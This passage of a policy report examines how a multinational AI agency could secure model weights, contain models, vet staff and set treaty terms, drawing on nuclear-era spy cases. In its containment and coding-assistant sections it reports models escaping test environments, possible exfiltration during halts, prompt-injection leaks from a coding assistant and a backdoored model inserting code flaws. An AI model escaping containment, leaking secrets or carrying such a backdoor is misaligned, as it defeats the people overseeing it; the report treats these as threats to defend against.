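The leading AI companies are well short of SL5. Anthropic's deputy security chief and OpenAI's security chief contributed to the SL5 draft, but the task force aims to make the level reachable by 2028 or 2029, which implies that nobody had reached it in March 2026. Thiergart said in a talk titled *Security* that AI developers sometimes still kept model weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though this was becoming less common.

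Public commitments have been modest as well. Nevo noted in 2025 that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and that OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Anthropic's protections of May 2025 did not cover attacks by the states most determined to get in. Nevo blames incentives more than ignorance. A company suffers only part of the damage from a theft, and if it spends heavily on security while its rivals don't, it falls behind. Governments that owned a laboratory would bear more of the damage, but they would worry just as much about falling behind.

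The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, also does not require SL5. A company that signs must set a security goal that covers at least insiders and non-state outside attackers, plus any other attackers it expects, so the minimum is close to SL3. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) describes how the company handles its duties under EU and Californian law. Its risk procedures apply to models that OpenAI has released, and to internal models only in some cases, for risks that come from getting around oversight. Similar rules would miss much of a joint agency's most sensitive work, because that work would involve models the agency would never release.

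Outside assessments suggest that ordinary data centre standards don't help much. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) concluded that the common standards were not designed for frontier training sites. These sites concentrate far more value in one place than a normal data centre, and so attract states and sophisticated insiders. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a first draft from July, examines threats and gaps and gives what NIST calls basic recommendations. An agency that started now couldn't copy a finished official standard or a company.

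### Where to build, and whose equipment to trust

A joint agency would have to decide which member's territory to use. Physical attack is now a realistic concern for data centres. On 1 March 2026 Iran targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a drone damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*. Iran later threatened a $30 billion AI data centre in the Emirates but did not strike it. A small neutral host would struggle to prevent such an attack. A large military power could defend the site better, but it could also seize it, as Forethought fears the US might.

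Spreading the work over several countries, as Forethought's plan does, would lower both risks but make training harder. The SL5 draft confines each weight enclave to one building and doesn't allow direct network links between enclaves, so large transfers between them would have to go by courier on encrypted disks. When two sites train one model together, they regularly exchange updates to its weights, and one full uncompressed set of updates can be as large as the model. A connection fast enough to send that set is also fast enough for someone to steal the weights in the time one exchange takes. Thiergart and colleagues mention daily exchanges by courier for some kinds of training, which they call speculative.

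The best compromise is probably to train each model at one site and keep encrypted copies of finished models in several countries. Researchers wouldn't all have to move to the training site. The draft allows distant offices on the outer network if they meet the same building standards and each connection uses two encryption devices from different manufacturers. That matters for recruitment. Dean Ball, then at George Mason University, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would go to a startup instead.

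Sharing a building with a rival is dangerous even without hacking. Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, warns that an attacker could walk into a commercial data centre that rents space to both American and Chinese companies and plant a device or alter the hardware. In a joint US-China laboratory, staff from both countries would have a right to be in the building. The usual advice on equipment would also fail. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the American think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends that the US government discourage buying data centre components from China, and Beijing would presumably have the same concern about American ones.

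Members that distrust each other's suppliers could test the chips. Under the SL5 draft, the buyer checks a sample before accepting delivery. If a thief has altered a fraction f of the chips and inspectors test n of them at random, the chance that they find no altered chips is about (1 − f)ⁿ. If one chip in a thousand is altered, testing 500 misses them all 61% of the time, and testing 3,000 misses them all 5% of the time. This assumes that inspectors can recognise an altered chip, which is doubtful if the alteration happened in the factory. But a single altered chip would usually hold only a slice of a large model, so a thief would need several in the right places.

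Each member would want its own inspectors, but every inspector is also a foreign official with a reason to be near the machines. The agency could pair inspectors from two members, escort them, and let them choose samples but not take anything away. It could also reduce how much they need to see. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes that developers give at least one independent body a cryptographic commitment to every saved version of a model. The commitment works like a fingerprint that reveals nothing about the model but lets the body check later that nobody has swapped it for another. This would help members prove that the host had replaced a model, but it would not reveal whether the host had made an extra copy.

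### Keys that no member holds alone

The members can encrypt the weights and divide the key among themselves to stop any one government from copying the weights. Under Forethought's plan, six of the nine founding members would have to take part in decrypting them. Cryptographers have known how to divide a key in this way since 1979.

The simplest version relies on the fact that two points determine a line. Suppose three members want any two of them to be able to recover a key, and the key is 7. They pick a random slope, say 3, and work out 7 + 3x for x = 1, 2 and 3, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. The three members receive 10, 2 and 5. To recover the key, the first two members calculate the slope as 2 − 10 = −8, which counts as 3 because −8 and 3 differ by 11. They then subtract the slope from the first member's share to get 10 − 3 = 7. One member alone learns nothing about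 the key, because for every possible key from 0 to 10, exactly one slope would have produced that member's share. To require six members out of nine, they would replace the line with a curve that six points determine and five do not, and use a number vastly larger than 11.

The mathematics here is sound, but there are two practical difficulties. Whoever creates the key could keep a copy, so the members would have to generate it together, which is possible but takes care. And if six of nine members must agree, a bloc of four could lock everyone out of the model during a dispute by refusing.

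Weights are harder to protect while in use, because a computer has to decrypt them to run the model. In a design NVIDIA published, the model arrives encrypted. The hardware and software supply evidence that nobody has tampered with them, and a separate service checks this evidence before releasing the key into protected memory. The members could run that service jointly and release the key only if six of them approved. Anthropic worked with the security firm Pattern Labs on a similar approach, called confidential inference, which it describes as one part of a broader effort to protect its models.

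All of this depends on the chip's secrets staying hidden from the host country, which would have physical access to the chip for years. Chip makers exclude this kind of attack from their security guarantees. Training also uses the weights for months at a time, so the key would be active throughout. Divided keys should protect stored copies and backups well and make it much harder for a non-host member to steal the weights undetected, but they would mostly just delay a determined host.

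### Keeping models in

In 2026, AI models got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. The agency's defences therefore have to keep its models in as well as keep intruders out. Because several governments own the laboratory, a model that broke into a hospital or ministry abroad would cause a diplomatic crisis as well as a technical one, and the country affected might not believe it was an accident.

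In August OpenAI separated its riskier work from the internet, removed shared services that a model might exploit, reduced permanent access rights, and used models to test the boundaries with simulated attacks, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). It also applied its rules to software that only processes a model's output, since that output could compromise the software. These measures were sensible but not enough. On 20 September OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October because a research model had gained limited internet access.

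OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes a stricter arrangement. Frontier training now runs with no live internet access, the company's strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. In that time, about 400 kilobytes could leave through a boundary that lets out 1 gigabyte a day. That is a negligible part of a 2-terabyte model, but it is enough for 200 notes that could each hold an important research idea. More could leave before someone notices the problem and orders the halt.

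The SL5 draft already forbids outside connections, so the agency could start with the isolation that OpenAI eventually adopted. It would still have to watch the remaining ways out, including signed code, disks, and answers that people read and act on. Thiergart and colleagues consider the possibility that an advanced model might signal through its hardware's electromagnetic emissions, which is another reason for shielded racks. Isolation also makes testing harder, because a model that will eventually use the internet needs to be tested on something like it. The agency would have to build imitation websites and networks, and keep checking that none of them connected to a real one.

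### Signs that a claimed level is not real

A government asked to trust the site with its secrets should be suspicious if it finds any of the following.

- The only people who have certified the site work for it. An SL5 claim is an argument, so someone with a reason to disagree should have examined it.
- The site claims SL5 for a model that the public can reach over the internet. Nevo said in 2025 that there was no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and know that nobody could extract its weights.
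- The limit on outgoing data is a software setting. A hacker who controls the servers can change a setting.
- The security plan relies on a chip maker's guarantee, and nobody has read which attacks the guarantee excludes.
- Researchers can open an interactive session on the machines that hold the weights, or there are old copies on laptops and backup drives that no one has counted.
- The site reached SL5 suspiciously quickly. If the project had chosen its building and chips before anyone thought about security, it would probably need new ones.
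- No skilled team has tried to break in. Nevo recommends quarterly exercises by American intelligence and military hackers, with previously unknown software flaws, physical intrusion and a real employee's login. An agency with several owners could have different members' services take turns, though each of them would learn exactly where the site was weak.

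## Vetting staff and limiting what each person knows

Fences, data diodes and shielded racks do little against a spy who works for the agency, because that person has authorized access. The agency can vet people before trusting them and limit what each person knows, so that nobody can give everything away. Both are harder when the staff come from several countries.

### Whose clearance counts

The agency could let each member vet its own nationals and have the other members accept the result (home vetting). Or it could investigate everyone itself, using the same questions and grounds for refusal (common vetting).

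In home vetting, each member government checks its own citizens. A Korean investigator can read Korean police files, talk to the applicant's old neighbours and recognise a strange gap in a Korean career, while a Canadian working for the agency could do little of this. Home vetting is also quick, because the members already have vetting services. But careless vetting by one member puts all of them at risk, and the other governments learn only that an applicant passed, not what doubts the investigators had.

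Common vetting would remove that difference and also cover staff from countries outside the group. But the agency has no intelligence service, so it would still have to ask members for their files, which they would hesitate to hand over. It would also hold records of its whole staff's debts, affairs and family troubles in one archive, which would be valuable to a blackmailer.

RAND's strictest standard for protecting ideas, ISL5, limits certain insights to people within "a single national clearance regime" and rules out routine sharing with foreign governments or foreign staff. Read literally, this prevents a multinational agency from reaching ISL5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do allow for an equivalent verification process, and common vetting might qualify, but they don't describe one that spans several countries.

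### Klaus Fuchs and home vetting

Fuchs was a German physicist and Communist Party member who fled to Britain in 1933. In 1941 he received British clearance for Tube Alloys, the British atomic bomb project. *'What did you do to them Klaus?'* (Kassimeris and Price, 2023) reports that MI5, the domestic security service, had concerns about him, but Rudolf Peierls, the physicist who had recruited him, vouched for him. Late that year Fuchs offered his knowledge to the Soviet Union.

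In 1943 Fuchs went to the United States with a team of British scientists. The FBI's file on him shows how little the Americans checked. The British had assured General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, that the whole team had clearance, and his organisation never asked the FBI to investigate any of them. The civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over in 1947 and kept the arrangement. When Fuchs planned a visit that autumn, British officials requested clearance on 22 October and the commission granted it on 7 November, apparently without an FBI check. Its general manager later explained that the commission accepted British and Canadian clearances "just as they accept ours".

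MI5's *Klaus Fuchs* reports that Fuchs had developed many of the designs, equations and techniques behind the first atomic bombs. The information he gave the Soviet Union, combined with other sources, helped it make rapid progress on what was effectively a copy of the American design. MI5 reviewed his record after the war and found nothing incriminating. It watched him for several months in 1947, when he happened to have broken off contact with his handlers. In 1949 it read his mail and tapped his telephone, again without result. American codebreakers caught him by reading Soviet messages. A London court sentenced him to 14 years in prison on 1 March 1950.

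Common vetting might have stopped Fuchs. The Americans would have heard about MI5's doubts, and they could have told the British that Fuchs had a sister in Massachusetts whose husband had been a Communist Party member. The FBI passed that on to British intelligence in September 1949, eight years after his first clearance. But Kassimeris and Price point out that Britain, putting victory first, cleared a significant number of scientists with communist sympathies whom it would have refused in peacetime. The same pressure would probably have weakened a common standard, and an AI agency that believes it is in a race will face it too.

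Home vetting also left the Americans dependent on Britain after Fuchs's arrest. The FBI sent an agent to London in February 1950, but British officials wouldn't let him see Fuchs, first because of the trial and then because of the appeal period and the political embarrassment. FBI officers began questioning Fuchs on 20 May, more than three months after his arrest, and he identified his American contact, Harry Gold. The FBI complained that the delay had seriously impaired its search for his contacts.

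### A. Q. Khan and the rule nobody applied

Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany did some vetting jointly for Urenco, their uranium enrichment partnership. All three governments had to agree before anyone from a fourth country could see centrifuge secrets. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, started work at FDO, a Dutch subcontractor, in May 1972. He visited the enrichment plant at Almelo within a week, according to a chronology from the Carnegie Endowment (2005).

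*Part 1* (2021), a summary of a British government file on the affair, explains how Khan got past the rule. A security officer did not tell the three governments' joint committee about him, and later had to retire because of it. The file gives two accounts of his clearance. In one he was cleared for secret documents, and in the other he was cleared only for "restricted" ones and saw the rest through a misunderstanding. Time's *How another country is joining the nuclear club* describes the Dutch check as a questionnaire, on which Khan wrote that he planned to become a Dutch citizen.

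Khan spent 16 days translating details of the German centrifuge. He took documents home, where his wife helped translate them. Colleagues saw him in the production area with a writing pad, and he asked staff to photograph centrifuge drawings for him. He lost his place on the project in 1975 and went back to Pakistan, but kept writing to Urenco staff and contractors for more information.

A secret Dutch report of 1979 concluded that Khan had been able to copy the 4M centrifuge, which was extremely advanced at the time. Kernenergie in Nederland recounts that the version given to the Dutch parliament in February 1980 left out the 4M. The public learned about the 4M from a radio programme in January 2005. By then Khan had confessed to selling nuclear technology to North Korea, Libya and Iran between 1986 and 1993. Once the design had reached Pakistan, the partners could not control where it went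 next.

The partners also lost time. In a debate recorded in Hansard (1979), the British MP Tam Dalyell said that people in responsible positions in the Netherlands had known of the breach for four years before Britain and West Germany heard about it. He argued that with earlier warning, British officials might have realised why Pakistan wanted to buy special high-frequency inverters and stopped the sales. Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher answered in January 1980 that the Dutch investigation had examined how far Dutch officials understood what Khan was doing (Hansard (1980)). Those officials may have been slow rather than secretive, but either way the partners were warned late.

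The three governments decided that their rules were adequate in principle and agreed to monitor them better. This was roughly right, since Khan's name would have gone to all three if anyone had applied the approval rule. It is less certain that they would have rejected him. Nothing in the British file suggests that he arrived in 1972 intending to steal, and *Part 1* says India's nuclear test in 1974 may have changed his mind. Even a perfect investigation in 1972 could therefore have correctly cleared him. Home vetting could not have helped, because his home country wasn't a member.

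### A mixed system

In March 1950 the FBI suggested that any country clearing a scientist for American atomic work should send a documented report, and that the scientist should also fill in a questionnaire for the FBI. An AI agency could build on this by having the applicant's home government investigate and send its findings, including any doubts, to a panel of officers from several member countries, which would decide by one common standard. For an applicant from a non-member country, a member would have to agree to do the investigation; otherwise the panel should reject the application.

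The panel should cover contractors from the start. Forethought's plan would hand AI development to one or more private companies, so much of the staff, like Khan, would work for a firm that the governments had hired. The Centre for Future Generations would keep an in-house research track, partly because it considers close internal collaboration essential to managing security. The agency should repeat the checks every few years, and sooner if events at home might change a person's loyalties.

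The mixed system has weaknesses. Intelligence services will remove anything that might expose a source, so the panel would often see a thinner file than the home government has. Members could also use the panel to keep out a rival's nationals, though nationality is a poor guide to loyalty. MI5 already distrusted foreign-born scientists, and after Fuchs's arrest it watched his closest colleagues for years. But Alan Nunn May, who had confessed in 1946 to passing atomic research to the Soviets, was British. Nationality would be an even poorer guide in a joint agency, where almost everyone is foreign to most of their colleagues.

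### The five levels for protecting ideas

Vetting will miss some people, so the agency also has to limit what each person can learn. RAND's five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, match the five classes of attacker. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it and adds to the protection for model weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give benchmarks for each level, but these are estimated minimums, not a full standard.

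| Level | Measures that begin here | Effect on a researcher's day |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Monitoring software on important computers; internal test models kept off the public internet; non-disclosure agreements that cover research methods | Hardly any |
| ISL2 | Sharing within the teams that need it; encrypted devices; security training; exit procedures for leavers; protection for whistleblowers | Small: some documents need a request |
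| ISL3 | Formal compartments with codewords and access lists; background checks on new staff; software that flags unusual behaviour; no personal devices or USB drives for AI research | Noticeable |
| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment; shielded and soundproof rooms; no phones in secure areas; approval for foreign travel; reporting of relationships; searches on leaving | Large, and partly outside working hours |
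| ISL5 | Isolated sites; government clearance or an equivalent; one top compartment per person; no remote work; travel bans; possibly living on site | Security comes before convenience, even during an outage |

Staff rules become much more intrusive at ISL4. Working under ISL3 is like working at a strict company, but at ISL4 the employer also wants to know whom researchers are dating and where they are going on holiday, and it reviews online posts that might touch on sensitive work. The agency expects attacks by states, so it would need at least ISL4 for its most valuable ideas and ISL5 for the few that the leading powers want most.

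These rules would hurt a multinational staff more than a national one. A travel restriction means fewer conferences for an American at an American site, but a Japanese colleague there could have to ask permission to visit her parents. Reporting her relationships would also be more sensitive, because she would be giving foreign officials the kind of information that spies use for blackmail. The agency could let staff report to a security officer from their own country, but that officer might not pass on something the other officers should know.

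The 20 specialists whom RAND consulted agreed on the basics at ISL1 and ISL2, and on compartments as the foundation for protecting ideas. They disagreed about soundproofing and shielding, and about measures that slow research down. Few denied that strong security was needed or that it was expensive. They disagreed about whether it was worth the expense in a particular organisation, which a panel of security specialists can't settle for an agency that doesn't exist yet.

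Brass-Gershovich and colleagues follow one request through all the levels. A fictional Dr. Chen, who selects training data, needs to know how a secret training recipe depends on the data. With no rules, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At ISL1 she looks it up herself, as any employee could, so a thief would need only one stolen password. At ISL2 she asks her manager, and the training team's leader sends a summary that answers her question without including the recipe.

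At ISL3, when a researcher in another compartment asks the training compartment for a summary, someone there writes it, and the monitoring system raises an alert because the two compartments have never exchanged anything before. At ISL4, two people must approve the summary, her copy carries a hidden mark that would identify her if it leaked, and the computer tracks every document she bases on it. At ISL5, she doesn't know who works in the training compartment. Her request goes through administrators who aren't allowed to see technical content, two researchers write the answer, a security officer reviews it, and two people deliver it on a disk. She would get the information she needs at every level, but at ISL5 she would probably ask far fewer questions, and she couldn't follow up on an answer informally.

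### Dividing 300 researchers

Suppose the agency has 300 researchers in one training programme and divides them into six compartments. All the figures in this example are illustrative.

| Compartment | Researchers | What they know |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 70 | Which text and code to use, and how to clean it |
| Architecture | 40 | The model's basic design |
| Main training | 60 | Settings and schedule for the big run |
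| Later training | 60 | How to turn the raw model into a useful one |
| Testing | 40 | What the model can do, and where it fails |
| Computing | 30 | How to run all this efficiently on the chips |

Before the staff are divided into compartments, all 300 can learn the full recipe. Afterwards someone still has to combine the parts, so suppose two people from each compartment form an integration group. Twelve people, or 4% of the staff, then know the full recipe. The agency could reduce that number by having a build system combine the parts automatically when a run starts, which RAND recommends from ISL3 upwards. Under a strict reading of ISL5, nobody could belong to more than one top compartment, so the integration group would need its own compartment and its members would have to leave their old teams.

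Suppose that each person has a 0.1% chance per year of leaking everything they know, independently of the others. Without compartments, the chance that the full recipe leaks in a year is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%. If only twelve people know the full recipe, it is 1 − 0.999¹², or about 1.2%. Compartments limit what each person can leak but don't make anyone less likely to leak, so the chance that somebody leaks something is still 26%.

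The drawback of compartments is that they limit who can talk to whom. There are 44,850 possible pairs among 300 people, and only 7,950 of them, about 18%, are in the same compartment. Dr. Chen couldn't talk freely with the main training team, nor could the architecture and computing teams talk freely about shaping a model to suit the chips. A tester who caught the model cheating couldn't freely ask the later-training team what they had rewarded it for, and a safety researcher who wanted to trace a bad habit from the data to the finished model would need access to nearly everything.

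The agency can choose which conversations to keep. Merging the data and main training groups would let another 4,200 pairs of staff discuss their work, raising the share of pairs who can to 27%, but one leaker in the merged group of 130 could then give away two parts of the recipe. The agency should probably record for a few months who asks whom for what, then draw the boundaries between the groups that make the fewest requests of each other. RAND's ISL4 measures also include rotating people through sensitive jobs, so that a stand-in notices anything odd. The agency would have to rotate people within compartments, because each move between compartments would give another person knowledge of two.

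These calculations assume that leakers act alone, but a member government could ask its own nationals for what they know. If a member supplied 30 of the 300 researchers and the agency assigned them at random, the member would have someone in all six compartments more than nine times in ten. Six employees loyal to that government, each knowing no more than a sixth of the subject, could then assemble most of the recipe at their ministry. The agency could keep each member's nationals out of one compartment, but two members excluded from different compartments could trade information. If the United States supplied half the researchers, keeping Americans out of any large compartment would leave that compartment short of staff.

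### AI agents and coding assistants

An AI agent can quickly undo these limits. If the agency trained one coding assistant on the files of all six compartments and gave it to everyone, the assistant would hold the full recipe and 300 people could question it, but the access lists would show nothing wrong.

Such an assistant could leak secrets by accident or because an attacker made it do so. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite researchers who showed in 2025 that planted instructions could make GitHub's Copilot Chat, a commercial coding assistant, leak code and passwords from private repositories. They also cite an Anthropic experiment with models that wrote safe code until the year in the prompt changed, then inserted security flaws. Standard safety training failed to remove this behavior. An attacker who planted something similar in an agency's assistant could have it collect secrets and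 wait before leaking them.

RAND's measures cover part of the problem. From ISL2 up, training a model on secret material requires a review first, and the model must stay within the same security boundary as the material. From ISL4 up, developers who handle sensitive insights may not use coding assistants that send data to an outside company. An isolated agency would run its own assistants, so its main worry would be an assistant that moves between teams.

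The agency could treat an AI agent much like a member of staff, with a few stricter rules. An agent working for Dr. Chen should be able to open only what she can open, and only the part that her task requires. Its notes and memory should stay in her compartment when the task ends. The agency should log and review messages between agents from different compartments as it would a transfer between people. A model trained on a compartment's files should count as one of those files, because clearing its memory won't remove what it learned from its weights.

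This would mean at least six assistants, each with less information than one shared assistant would have. People would repeat work because, for example, the computing team's assistant would have no record of ideas the architecture team had already tried and dropped.

An AI go-between could recover some of the lost conversations by reading both compartments and giving Dr. Chen a safe summary in seconds instead of days. But it would hold at least as much information as the two compartments combined, and a patient user could ask it many questions that are harmless on their own and combine the answers. If the agency tries this, it should start with a fixed list of questions and have a person check the answers. One advantage over a human go-between is that the agency can record everything the AI reads and writes.

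### Do more members mean more leaks?

Forethought favours an international project, but says one drawback compared with a purely American one is that more actors could make information security harder. Each member adds a vetting system that might be weak, a government that might take information for its own use, and more people with access. If 20 officials in each member's capital see everything the 300 researchers know, and each person still has a 0.1% chance of leaking in a year, a national project would have 320 people who could leak and a 27% annual chance of a leak. A project with nine members would have 480 such people and a 38% chance.

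Weak vetting would do more damage than that. If one member supplied 30 of the 300 researchers and those 30 were ten times as likely to leak, the chance of a leak would rise from 26% to about 44%, without counting officials. This is a good reason to set common standards and to turn down any member that won't meet them.

But the number of people who know the secrets matters at least as much as the number of countries involved. Under the same assumption, a national project with 3,000 people who all knew everything would have a 95% chance of a leak in a year. A joint laboratory could easily be safer if it limited its secrets to a few hundred people and sent member governments its conclusions rather than its methods.

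Members can also watch one another. MI5 missed several chances to catch Fuchs, and an ally's codebreaking exposed him. A government that has cleared a spy has a motive not to look too hard, which its partners don't share. But the Khan affair shows that partners can only help if they have some information about each other's staff. Britain and West Germany had good reason to object to Khan but didn't know he was there.

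A purely national project would be a target too, and its own citizens can betray it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues name Ana Montes, who spied out of ideology, and Robert Hanssen, who did it for money. Both were Americans with US clearances who worked for US intelligence or law enforcement. More outsiders would also have a reason to steal from a national project, including friendly governments that would have been members of a joint one. Forethought wants to reduce that motive even among countries outside a joint project, by offering those that stop training frontier models cheap access to the project's AI and a share of its equity. This might satisfy a country that mainly wants to use the technology, but it would do much less to stop one that fears what the members will do with it.

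## Agreements among the member governments

A country that joins the agency will share secrets with people it can't arrest, in a building it may not control, so it will want the terms set in a treaty first. Governments have already written such terms for a military alliance, joint nuclear research, uranium enrichment and chemical weapons inspections, and the agency's lawyers could reuse much of that language.

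### A common scale

Each member needs to know what the others' classification labels mean. American officials use Top Secret, Secret and Confidential. Britain abolished its Confidential level in 2014, so a British official who receives an American Confidential document needs a rule for handling it. Governments usually agree on a table of equivalent levels, and each promises to protect its partners' secrets as it would its own.

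NATO's *Agreement between the Parties to the North Atlantic Treaty* (1997) is a short example. Each ally must keep the label that came with a document and protect the document accordingly. The allies set common standards, but each clears its own nationals before they start work involving anything marked Confidential or higher. This home vetting has the same weakness that let Fuchs through. The allies help with each other's investigations on request.

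The EU Council's 2013 security rules classify information by how much its disclosure could harm the EU or a member state, from exceptionally grave harm at the top level to disadvantage at the lowest. But a leak can hurt one member much more than another. If the agency found a way to train models on far fewer chips, the United States might consider the method a vital secret, while a member with few chips might want everyone to have it.

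Article 24 of the treaty that founded Euratom, the European nuclear research community, covers research results that could harm a member's defence interests. If the European Commission thinks a result of the joint research programme could do so, it provisionally gives the result one of four security levels set up by a 1958 regulation and sends the result to the member states. They have three months to ask for a different level or none. The highest level that any of them requests then applies, and only a unanimous vote of the Council can lower it.

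Applying the highest security level that any member requests reassures the most nervous member, but it would make an AI agency too secretive. If each of nine members independently has a 10% chance of requesting a higher level than a result needs, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61%. A three-month response period is also long for AI research. The agency could keep the rule but give members two weeks to respond and let any increase lapse after a year unless most members renew it.

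| Body | Levels, highest first | Who decides the level | Who must agree before outsiders see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO | Cosmic Top Secret, NATO Secret, NATO Confidential, NATO Restricted | Whoever produced the information | The same party |
| EU Council | EU Top Secret, EU Secret, EU Confidential, EU Restricted | Whoever produced the information | The same party |
| Euratom | Eura Top Secret, Eura Secret, Eura Confidential, Eura Restricted | The Commission at first, then the most cautious member | Depends on the agreement with the outside country |
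| Urenco, under the Treaty of Almelo (1970) | National levels treated as equivalent | The three governments, through a joint committee | All three governments |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | OPCW Highly Protected, OPCW Protected, OPCW Restricted | The country that supplied the information, or the Director-General | Usually the country concerned |

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the only one of these that includes most of the world's rivals. Its 193 members include the United States, Russia, China and Iran. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit factories and military sites, where they could learn a lot that is unrelated to chemical weapons. Under the convention's confidentiality annex, the OPCW may ask only for the minimum information it needs, and a country may hide unrelated secrets if it can still show that it is complying. Staff sign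 secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. A country gets 30 days' notice before a staff member receives clearance to see confidential information about its activities.

These rules can work among rivals because an inspector doesn't need to know how a factory makes its products. Researchers in a joint US-China laboratory would need to know how the models work, so the annex would help with inspecting the site but not much with sharing its research.

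### Originator control

A government will share more information if it keeps control over what it shares. Under originator control, whoever supplied a piece of information must consent before anyone passes it on. NATO members may not disclose classified information belonging to NATO or to each other to outsiders without the originator's consent. The EU's rules also require the originator's written consent before anyone lowers a document's classification level.

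When a document combines information from several governments, any one of them could keep the whole document secret. This could happen, for example, to a report on a model that the agency tested on material from the German, Japanese and Canadian power grids. A NATO directive partly addresses this problem by requiring an originator that objects to declassifying its share of a combined document to give the earliest date or event at which it will agree or reconsider. The agency should adopt this rule and ask each contributor to put its secrets in a separate annex so that the rest of the document can circulate.

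Training AI models on members' data raises a problem that NATO's drafters didn't face. If Germany's grid data were used to train a model, nobody could reliably remove it from the weights afterwards, so Germany could plausibly claim a veto over every future use of the model. The members should settle this before training starts. A contributor could give up its veto over the finished model or let the agency use its data only for testing. The agency should count as the originator of anything its staff discover. Otherwise, a member could claim a result because one of its citizens had the idea.

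Some results will be valuable but not dangerous. NATO allows the originator of a document to restrict it to a named group even if it is unclassified. NATO (2002) gives the example "EF 2000 Project ONLY", a marking for the Eurofighter aircraft. The agency could use a similar label for members-only results that don't justify locked rooms and clearances.

Originator control could prevent some likely members from keeping a promise they have already made. According to the text from the Government of the Netherlands, the signatories of the Paris Declaration agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and in a public repository. These findings could include test methods, benchmarking tools and the results of stress tests, but the signatories didn't define "non-sensitive". Four of the nine founding members in Forethought's plan signed (Canada, Japan, the Netherlands and the UK),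 but the US did not. If an American objection were enough to make a finding sensitive, the four could publish almost nothing without breaking their promise. The treaty should therefore require any member that objects to publication to explain why by a deadline.

### Whose law applies at the site

Joint organisations usually sign an agreement with the country that hosts them. Under it, the host's police can't enter the premises without the director's permission, its courts can't demand the organisation's files, and staff have immunity for what they do in their jobs. CERN and the OPCW have such agreements. Such an agreement would give the agency grounds for complaint if the host seized the data centre, but no means of getting it back.

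The Centre for Future Generations recommends setting the institution up as a joint undertaking, a legal form that the EU already uses for research partnerships, under Article 187 of one of its two main treaties. It thinks this would give the institution accountability and the freedom to act like a startup. A joint undertaking would also be quicker to set up than negotiating a new organisation. But Britain, Switzerland and Canada would be joining a body governed by laws they have no vote on, and an agency with the US as its largest member would almost certainly need its own treaty.

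Legal immunity could protect staff who leak secrets from prosecution. At the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the Director-General must investigate suspected breaches of confidentiality and can discipline staff. In serious cases, the Director-General can also waive their immunity so that a national court can try them. A separate commission hears disputes involving both a country and the OPCW. The AI agency would need similar rules, but it shouldn't leave the decision to waive immunity to one person, who might come from the same country as the suspect.

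The member governments should also agree on who prosecutes a Canadian who leaks a Dutch secret in Germany. Many secrecy laws protect only the secrets of the country that passed them, and governments often refuse to extradite people for spying. Article 194 of the Euratom treaty is a good solution. Each member must treat a leak of Euratom secrets as an offence against its own secrecy laws, and must prosecute any offender within its jurisdiction if another member or the Commission asks. The duty to keep the secrets continues after a person leaves the job.

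Prosecution still wouldn't reach everyone. Britain could try Fuchs for passing secrets in New York and Boston because he had become a British subject and was living in Britain. A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the conviction because he had not been properly summoned, and by then he was safely in Pakistan. A member government would also be reluctant to prosecute a leak its own officials had ordered, so the treaty needs penalties against governments, such as suspending a member's access or keeping its deposit.

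### What a member gets for joining

"Members-only" could mean anything from a two-page summary to a copy of the model weights. The founding countries in Forethought's proposal would have unequal votes, and members could have unequal access too. Partners in the American-led F-35 fighter programme had different levels of access depending on how much they paid. Only Britain was at the top level, but in 2009 the American programme office said that no partner would get the aircraft's software source code.

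A member can benefit from a technology without learning how it works. The Urenco partners allowed plants in the United States and France to use their centrifuges under treaties of 1992 and 2005, but only as a "black box" whose workings the local operators may not see. The agency could similarly let members use a model through a secure connection while keeping the weights itself. Members could check what the model does, but they couldn't keep using it if the agency cut them off.

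Members should probably have equal access to findings about dangers and less equal access to methods. If a model can help someone attack hospitals, every member needs to know so that it can protect its own, but it doesn't need to know how the model was trained. The agency could keep the full methods internal and give governments a summary of what each technique achieves and what it costs. Smaller members will reasonably complain that the host country learns the methods anyway through its citizens on the staff, so the agency should offer every member some research posts.

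Whatever access the members agree on should be a legal right. The UK's AI Security Institute helped test the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model before its release in June 2026. But ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic did not give the institute this later model for pre-release testing, although similar American organisations got it. The institute depended on the company's goodwill, and a member with no written right to access would be in much the same position.

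Limits on military use are harder to write for AI than for uranium. NATO's members may use shared secrets only for the alliance's purposes, and Urenco's governments promised that their partnership wouldn't help any country without nuclear weapons to get them. Inspectors can measure how far someone has enriched uranium, but a model that finds software flaws is as useful for attack as for defence. The agency could log what members ask its models, but a defence ministry won't want eight other governments reading its questions. It may be more honest to permit defensive military work, ban a short list of uses such as weapons of mass destruction, and accept that the agency can't fully check compliance.

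The members also need a rule on passing results to companies. A French minister might reasonably want to give a new method to Mistral, a French AI company, but then Mistral's staff, investors and customers could all get access to it more easily. The simplest rule would bar members from passing anything to a company, even a domestic one, without the agency's consent.

### How anyone would notice a breach

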